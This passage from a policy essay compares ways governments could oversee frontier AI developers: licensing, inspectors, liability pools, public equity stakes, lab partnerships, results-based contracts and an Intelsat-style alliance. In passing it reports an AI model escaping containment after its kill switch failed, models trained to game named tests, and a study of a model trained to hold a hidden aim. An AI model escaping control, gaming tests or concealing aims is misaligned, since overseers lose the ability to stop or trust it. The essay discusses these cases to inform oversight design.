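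A regulator could follow the two-step reactor licence and issue separate permits for training and release. Justice Douglas's objection would apply too, since the regulator would hesitate to refuse a release permit for a model on which a company had already spent billions. The regulator could reduce this pressure by announcing, before training starts, which test results would block release.

### Who inspects

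The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its own inspectors at every nuclear power station, and frontier developers could have them too. METR's review suggests why this matters. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but METR had no legal right to see those examples.

The accord lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, which is a weaker substitute. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they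 audited polluted less. A licensing agency could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. This would work even though nobody can measure a model's overall risk, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

### What a regulator could suspend

The FAA's power to ground rockets is a fairly good precedent for suspending AI models that customers reach over the internet. The June directive took two such models offline within days of their release, before many customers had come to depend on them. Suspending a model after a year of use could disrupt hospitals and banks, and a regulator would be slower to order it.

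A developer that pauses a training run mainly loses computing time, because it saves copies of the model during training and can restart from one later. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. A licence would have let a regulator decide when OpenAI could resume.

A regulator cannot suspend a model once its weights are public, so it would have to check the model before release. But the federal framework covers only closed models, according to 高. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and help defenders find security flaws. These benefits are real, but they do not justify skipping the only check that could come in time. A regulator could approve open release when tests show that a model adds little to what people can already download.

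### Who pays for harm

Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. A licence could require developers to carry insurance, with the government paying some of the claims that exceed the coverage. The government may do this for rocket launches and once promised to do it for large reactors. For launches, the FAA sets the required insurance at the largest loss it thinks reasonably likely. An AI regulator would have to guess that amount, and insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base a premium.

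They also worry about many claims arriving at once. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. A flaw in a popular AI model could cause similar or larger losses.

The case for a federal guarantee is weaker than it was for reactors in 1957. Reactor manufacturers and utilities threatened to stop work without one, but AI developers have built their businesses without one and had little trouble raising money. Public money would mostly protect shareholders. The shared pool that reactor owners now finance is a better model. If each of the six companies in the accord promised to pay up to $10 billion after an accident, victims could draw on $60 billion, about four times the reactor pool. The companies would also have a reason to object when one of them was careless.

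Some disasters would cost more than any pool could pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that show a company was risking a much larger one. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $10 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident instead. If courts charged an extra $100 billion after the minor accident, the company would also expect to pay $10 billion, and would have a reason to stop the practice.

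Weil's idea suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but courts would need the probabilities that regulators lack. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so Congress or the states would probably have to pass a new law, and companies would challenge it.

### Accidents that harm bystanders

The learning period in spaceflight leaves passengers, who have signed a warning, with little protection, but people on the ground keep theirs. Hugging Face was like someone on the ground, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

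A learning period for AI could reasonably cover a business that tries an experimental agent on its own isolated computers after receiving written warnings. This exception would be narrow, because most business systems hold other people's data and connect to other companies. For everyone else, the rules on containment and incident reports should apply from the start. American law now does almost the reverse, giving bystanders little protection in advance and leaving them to sue afterwards.

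Legislators could still let developers choose how to meet those rules while methods are changing quickly. But they should set an end date for that freedom and require developers to share accident data, since RAND found no evidence that two decades of freedom had helped space companies write safety standards.

### Capture and political pressure

A regulator may start to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Congress made this more likely at the Atomic Energy Commission by having it promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The officials who now supervise the AI accord also have other interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and his agencies use AI. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, was the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. A separate agency that neither promotes nor buys AI would have less reason to overlook a risk.

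The most serious objection to licensing is that it could give the president a way to punish a company. In the dispute over military use of Claude, officials could attack only Anthropic's government business and its dealings with military contractors. If they had controlled its licence, they could have threatened everything it sells. Congress could require published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal, and let a company keep an existing licence until a court had ruled, unless the agency showed an immediate danger. These protections would help, but they depend on officials obeying the courts.

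Established companies might benefit too. If an application cost $20 million, that would be 0.05% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, but a fifth of the funds of a start-up that had raised $100 million. Requiring licences only above a high compute threshold would largely avoid this problem, because such a start-up could not afford to train a frontier model. It would have to adapt someone else's, and minor changes should not require a licence.

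The leading closed developers disagree about how AI should be regulated. According to 高, Anthropic supports compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a national standard to replace state laws, and Google prefers voluntary audits, verified by an industry-backed body under federal supervision. All three could gain from rules that made open models harder to publish, so a regulator should be sceptical of their advice on open models.

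### Inspectors, delay and moving abroad

Licensing frontier AI would not take a huge staff. If six developers each released four models a year, and each review occupied 15 specialists for a month, 30 full-time specialists could do the 24 reviews. The agency would also need inspectors based at the companies. For comparison, the FAA's space office had 158 staff in 2024. Hiring the right people would be the harder problem, because federal pay is capped. Congress could lift the cap for the agency and charge developers for its costs, as it charges reactor owners for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. A fee of 0.5% of Anthropic's computing bill alone would raise about $200 million a year.

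Delay is a stronger objection if Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest. A 30-day review would then use up a third of the lead in released products. It would reduce the lead in research by less, because a developer can train its next model while it waits. A 180-day review, the FAA's limit, could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Congress could set a short deadline, but it would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would encourage companies to submit confusing applications, and automatic refusal would penalize them for the agency's slowness.

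Some companies might move abroad to avoid licensing. The FAA licenses American companies wherever they launch, and the EU applies its AI rules to any developer that sells in the EU. The United States could do both. A developer that left would then gain little unless it also gave up American customers, and it would probably still have to rent computers from an American company.

Foreign developers that publish their weights are harder to control, and licensing would do no better against them than a state monopoly.

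## Shared ownership, contracts and joint projects

A government can take part in frontier AI without running or licensing it, by holding shares in the developers, working with them in public laboratories, paying them for particular results, or building AI jointly with other governments. In 2026, American politicians argued mostly about shares. President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all liked the idea of the public owning part of the industry but disagreed about how much it should own and whether the shares should carry any power.

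### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. His bill would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including developers, chipmakers and data-centre owners. They would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

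The bill would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes normally needed to issue new shares, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. Companies like Google and Meta would first have to separate their AI work from their other businesses within 90 days, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

The shares would go into a fund that could pay out 5% of its value each year, with part of that going to every American in cash. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payment would be more than $1,000 a person. OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only about a fifth of the $7 trillion, even at their valuations of late 2026. The table assumes that the transfer would not change what the companies are worth.

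| Public stake | Value | Payout at 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $137.5 billion | $6.9 billion | $20 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | $69 billion | $200 |
| 50% of all covered companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |

The source of the fund's cash is unclear. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private owners would hold the other half of the shares. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

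Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies fell in value. Taxpayers would put in no money, but a fund that owned half of every company would lose half of any fall in value. American share prices were historically high relative to earnings in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. If share prices halved, the yearly payment would drop to about $510.

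A less obvious clause, which could do more damage, would require a company to give the Treasury an equal number of shares whenever it issued new ones, even to pay its staff. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, already half public, sells $100 billion of new shares. The buyers expect to own 9.1% of a company now worth $1.1 trillion. The Treasury keeps its 50%, which rises in value from $500 billion to $550 billion. The earlier private owners are left with 40.9%, and the value of their stake falls from $500 billion to $450 billion.

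Anthropic raised about $118 billion in November 2026. Under this rule its earlier private owners would have lost about $59 billion, so they might have preferred to borrow or to build less. The bill would slow the companies most dependent on new investors, whatever their safety record, though some supporters might welcome a slowdown, since Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Google can pay for computers with profits from its other businesses, but it would lose that advantage after the forced separation.

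### What half the votes can do

A new seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency. The directors it chose could put those goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, and it could not coordinate the behaviour of competing companies.

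The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not protect themselves with special voting stock. At Anthropic, the Treasury would get half the class that now carries 50.1% of the vote and half the class that lets a trust elect most of the board. A class designed for one owner seems unlikely to work with two.

If the commission's directors hold half the seats on a company's board, they can block a decision but cannot pass one alone. Suppose researchers report that a partly trained model is behaving suspiciously. If the company's rules require the board to approve each stage of training, the commission's directors can stop the run by withholding approval. If managers may continue until the board tells them to stop, a tied vote lets the run continue. A legislator who cared mainly about dangerous training runs would therefore need to write the approval rule into the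 bill, which would not require the government to take any shares.

The commission's independence is also uncertain. The president would nominate its members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House drew up. No more than four members could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Trump has dismissed members of other commissions with similar protection, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let several of those dismissals stand while the officials sued. A president who controlled the commission would control half the votes at every large American developer. The effect on political power would be close to that of a state monopoly, though the companies would still compete with each other.

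The bill has little chance under a Republican Congress, and it has not become law.

### A gift of 5 percent

Altman's proposal would give the public much less. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, OpenAI executives suggested that each leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a body modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

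On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces" of the AI companies "could be given to the American public", making the public a partner, and that he had spoken to all of the companies, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Altman had first raised the idea with him in early 2025. Anthropic was not taking part in the proposal, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). It has instead suggested payments to Americans funded by a tax on the AI sector. No frontier developer is known to have handed over any shares.

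At the assumed dividend rate, a 5% stake in OpenAI would bring the public about $9 a person each year. An ordinary 5% stake in either OpenAI or Anthropic would give the public almost no control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on most matters.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of grants and other promised funding into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government wanted "a piece of the action" in return for its money, as quoted in Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories.

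| | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | About 10% | 5% | 50% |
| What the state pays | $8.9 billion of promised funding | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public votes | Usually follow the board | Not settled | Half of every class |
| Board seats | None | Not settled | As many as the votes allow |
| Power to stop a training run | Not applicable | None from an ordinary 5% holding | Possible if the board must approve the run |

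Intel needed the money and the government wanted an American chip factory, so each side had something to offer. OpenAI does not need $62.5 billion of public money and would receive none, but it might gain goodwill from officials who had just asked it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI may sincerely want to share wealth, but a gift to its regulator is an awkward way to do it.

A "golden share" gives the government more precise control. In June 2025 the US government let Nippon Steel of Japan buy U.S. Steel in return for one. The share pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September U.S. Steel abandoned a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto. A golden share in an AI developer could let the president veto the release of model weights, a move abroad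 or the continuation of a suspicious training run. It would work like a licence condition that applied to a single company, and a president could likewise misuse it to punish an opponent.

### The shareholder as regulator

A government order delaying a new model might cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion. A public fund that owned 5% of the company would lose about $6 billion, and one that owned 50% would lose about $63 billion, so officials would have a new reason to allow the release.

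The government already has such an interest because corporate tax takes 21% of profits, so defenders could fairly dismiss the objection if the government owned shares in the whole industry. The objection would still apply if it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, since the tax gives officials no reason to prefer one company to the other. Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* warns that a shareholding state would gain an interest in the market share of particular firms. The danger of favouritism would be greatest in export controls and defence contracts, where officials already make decisions about individual companies.

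After the financial crisis, the US government owned about 61% of General Motors while also regulating its competitors. In February 2010 the transportation secretary told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, then said he had misspoken. Toyota's defenders accused the government of helping its own company. Regulators had good reason to investigate, and in 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to end a criminal case over misleading safety statements. Nobody proved that the government had favoured General Motors, but its ownership made an ordinary safety dispute look suspicious.

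The business publisher and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg predicted that government stakes in AI would lead to "cronyism", according to Fortune (2026). Donald Kimball worries in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that a state owner would never let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue them, but Congress could do so with other money, and would have a strong reason to if the fund paid every voter $1,000 a year.

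David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Sanders's plan on grounds of political power. He joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, and he admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. But he warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He argued that a centrally controlled AI could watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, so the United States might beat China but end up with a system like China's.

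Sacks's argument is strongest against a stake with board seats, because public directors could learn about a model's training and press for changes that outsiders would never see. It is weak against a 5% stake without votes. The government obtained a pause in cryptography research and held back several models without owning a share, which also weakens his argument. A non-voting stake avoids most of the danger he describes but gives the public no say over safety, so it is in effect a way to distribute money. A tax could do that too, and it would cover every company without making the state a part-owner of any.

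The government's existing stakes get little supervision. The 2008 bank rescue fund had its own inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits, but the inspector general still complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what banks did with the money. The $27 billion of stakes the government recently bought has no comparable oversight, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). There is also no federal wealth fund to hold donated AI shares, and the Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says an executive order cannot create one, as Leddy reports.

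Congress has been considering narrower rules. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon an account for buying company shares, with $250 million in the first year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The account could invest only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The shares would carry no votes, and no stake could exceed 40% of a company, as Wernick (2026) explains in *One Checkbook, One Call*. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Pentagon buy shares only in companies that could not raise private money on reasonable terms, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic.

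### Work in the national laboratories

The government already shares scientific work with AI companies. On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which links the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models and automated experiments. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show a working system on one of them. By Christmas, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

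The department controls access to its data and machines, and each company controls its own models. Both sides can gain, because the laboratories have measurements from decades of experiments that no company could repeat, and the companies have better models than the laboratories could train. They can also split the cost of hardware. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD and the department announced two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worth $1 billion in public and private money. The department would host the machines, its partners would pay for much of the equipment, and both sides would share the computing time.

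The Genesis Mission gives officials no authority over a company's commercial work. If a developer noticed strange behaviour in a model it was training for its customers, the Department of Energy could offer an expert and a laboratory but could not order the developer to stop. The mission's most likely failure is that a company uses public data to improve a product and returns little to the public, so the terms on who owns discoveries matter a great deal. The order directed the department to write policies on ownership but left the division of rights to later agreements.

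The national laboratories can be valuable partners in science, but they could not build a rival frontier model without far more money. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds most of their basic research, has a little over $8 billion a year for everything from particle physics to biology. In late 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on computing at almost five times that rate.

With that money, Congress could create a contractor-operated AI laboratory like the plants that made the first plutonium. The government would own the data centre and the weights, and a company or university would run the work for its costs plus a fee. Schneier and Sanders propose a sweeping version of this, in which developers would become national laboratories, but the government could instead set up one laboratory and leave the private developers alone.

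An advantage of this arrangement over buying a developer is that the government could replace a careless AI contractor and keep the weights and most of the researchers. When the contract to run Los Alamos changed hands in 2006 and again in 2018, most employees kept their jobs under the new employer. Officials could also stop a training run, because the state would have residual control.

Persuading a leading developer to bid would be harder. DuPont built the Hanford works for a fee of one dollar during the Second World War. On a project with $40 billion of yearly costs, a 1% fee would come to $400 million, which would attract a university but not a company that could build the same model and own it. Taxpayers would pay for overruns, and the department's experience at Hanford suggests that it would struggle to find out what its contractor was doing wrong. The arrangement would better suit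 a smaller laboratory devoted to testing and safety research. Such a laboratory would not have to compete commercially, and it could study dangerous abilities that a company would rather not develop.

### Buying security and safety

NASA paid SpaceX a fixed sum for each result, which worked well when NASA could describe the result and check it. Governments can also describe and check some of what they want from AI.

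A data centre that can resist a foreign intelligence service is a good candidate for a contract that pays by completed stage. Suppose the government offers two companies $1 billion each. It might pay $100 million for an approved design, $300 million for a finished building, $300 million if government hackers then spend three months failing to steal a decoy file, and the last $300 million after a developer has run a frontier model there for a year. A company that failed the hacking test would have received $400 million and would have to fix the building at its own expense. The company would own the data centre and decide how to run it, while the government would lose at most what it had paid for completed stages. A data centre could pass the test and still be insecure, because three months of failed attacks cannot rule out a patient spy on the staff.

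DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried paying for results in software security. In a contest that ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that DARPA had planted in widely used programs. Because DARPA knew what the planted flaws were, it could judge the contest fairly. The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 that nobody had planted. The winners received $4 million.

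Safety research usually has no known answers against which to check results. Nobody can set a price for "an AI that does not deceive its users", because nobody can confirm that it has been delivered. If the contract names a test, a developer can train its model to pass that test and collect the payment. One way around this is to create a problem with a known answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had access only to the model's answers, not to its weights or training data. A government could pay for methods that reliably find such planted aims in models the contractor has never seen. A method that passed might still miss an aim that arose by accident, so passing would be evidence of progress but would not prove that a model is safe.

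NASA also had much more bargaining power over SpaceX, which was almost out of money in 2008, than the government would have over a leading AI developer. The government would have to pay Anthropic nearly $4 billion a year to cover even a tenth of what the company was spending on computing by late 2026.

Companies have other reasons to want the government as a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for one dollar, presumably hoping that agencies would get used to the models, that their reputations would benefit, and that larger contracts would follow. This gives officials some influence over the terms of a federal product. But it did not persuade Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an agency paying one dollar has little leverage to ask a company to redesign its training.

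Land and electricity may give the government more bargaining power than money. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres and to require tenants to meet security standards. Trump revoked the order in July but kept the plan to use federal land. The Department of Energy chose four sites, including Paducah, Kentucky, where the privatised enrichment company had closed its plant in 2013. A developer short of electricity might accept a lease that required strong protection for model weights and gave inspectors access. But the lease would cover only activity on that site, so the developer could train its riskiest model elsewhere.

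Smaller suppliers are in roughly the position SpaceX was once in. Many independent groups that test models or study safety rely on grants, so a few hundred million dollars a year would expand what they could do. Paying several of them would also give the government advice that is independent of the developers.

### An Intelsat for AI

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed in 2025 that an international project to build AGI should copy Intelsat, the satellite venture that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The usual models for such a project are the Manhattan Project, which made a weapon, and CERN, the European laboratory for pure physics research. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI would be mainly a commercial technology, as communications satellites were, and that Intelsat brought the United States and its allies more than the United States would have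 gained alone.

Suppose an AI project followed Intelsat's later rules and spent $40 billion a year. If South Korea accounted for 5% of its use, it would pay $2 billion a year, receive 5% of the returns and cast 5% of the votes. A rich country that could not build a frontier developer by itself could afford that.

The voting rules would matter most for safety. Imagine a project in which the United States has 52% of the votes and its allies share the other 48%:

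| Rule for continuing a risky training run | Who can make it continue | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two thirds | The United States with allies holding about 15% | The United States alone, or allies holding just over a third |
| Unanimity | Everyone together | Any member |

A two-thirds voting rule looks best, since Washington could not ignore serious doubts among its allies and one nervous government could not block the project. Having foreign staff and auditors on site would also make it harder for an American president to misuse the AI secretly. But the votes would give members little control if the computers were in the United States and American officials could take them over. Members might want to place some of the data centres abroad or divide the keys needed to run the model.

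The United States would want something in return for sharing control. In 1964 it alone could launch the satellites. It has less of an advantage in AI, because its developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips. A partnership limited to allies could offer those countries a share of the AI and ask them to keep the best chips and equipment from everyone else. The nearest thing so far is the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, in which the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other countries promised to co-operate on supplies for AI. It did not create a joint model or give members voting rights. American policy has otherwise been to sell AI to allies, which does not require giving them any control over it.

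Ownership is the biggest practical difference between Intelsat and a joint AI project. When Intelsat began, no private company had a worldwide satellite business to give up. The governments in an AI project would need to buy, hire or compete with developers, and any of these would cost far more than satellites did. An alliance that left out China might also provoke a rival project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm because two telephone systems can exist side by side, but two AI projects racing each other would be more dangerous.

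The enrichment company Urenco is a closer test of shared control over a dangerous technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop uranium centrifuges together. Managers run the business, while a committee of the three governments decides unanimously on matters such as safeguards and technology transfers. Urenco has been a commercial success for decades and still supplies reactors in the United States, where the enrichment company that Congress privatised failed.

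Security was a weakness of Urenco, the joint British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment project. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors and translated secret German documents about the centrifuges. He took designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A joint AI project would have more partners and subcontractors than a national one, and someone who stole a model's weights would not need to build a factory to use them.
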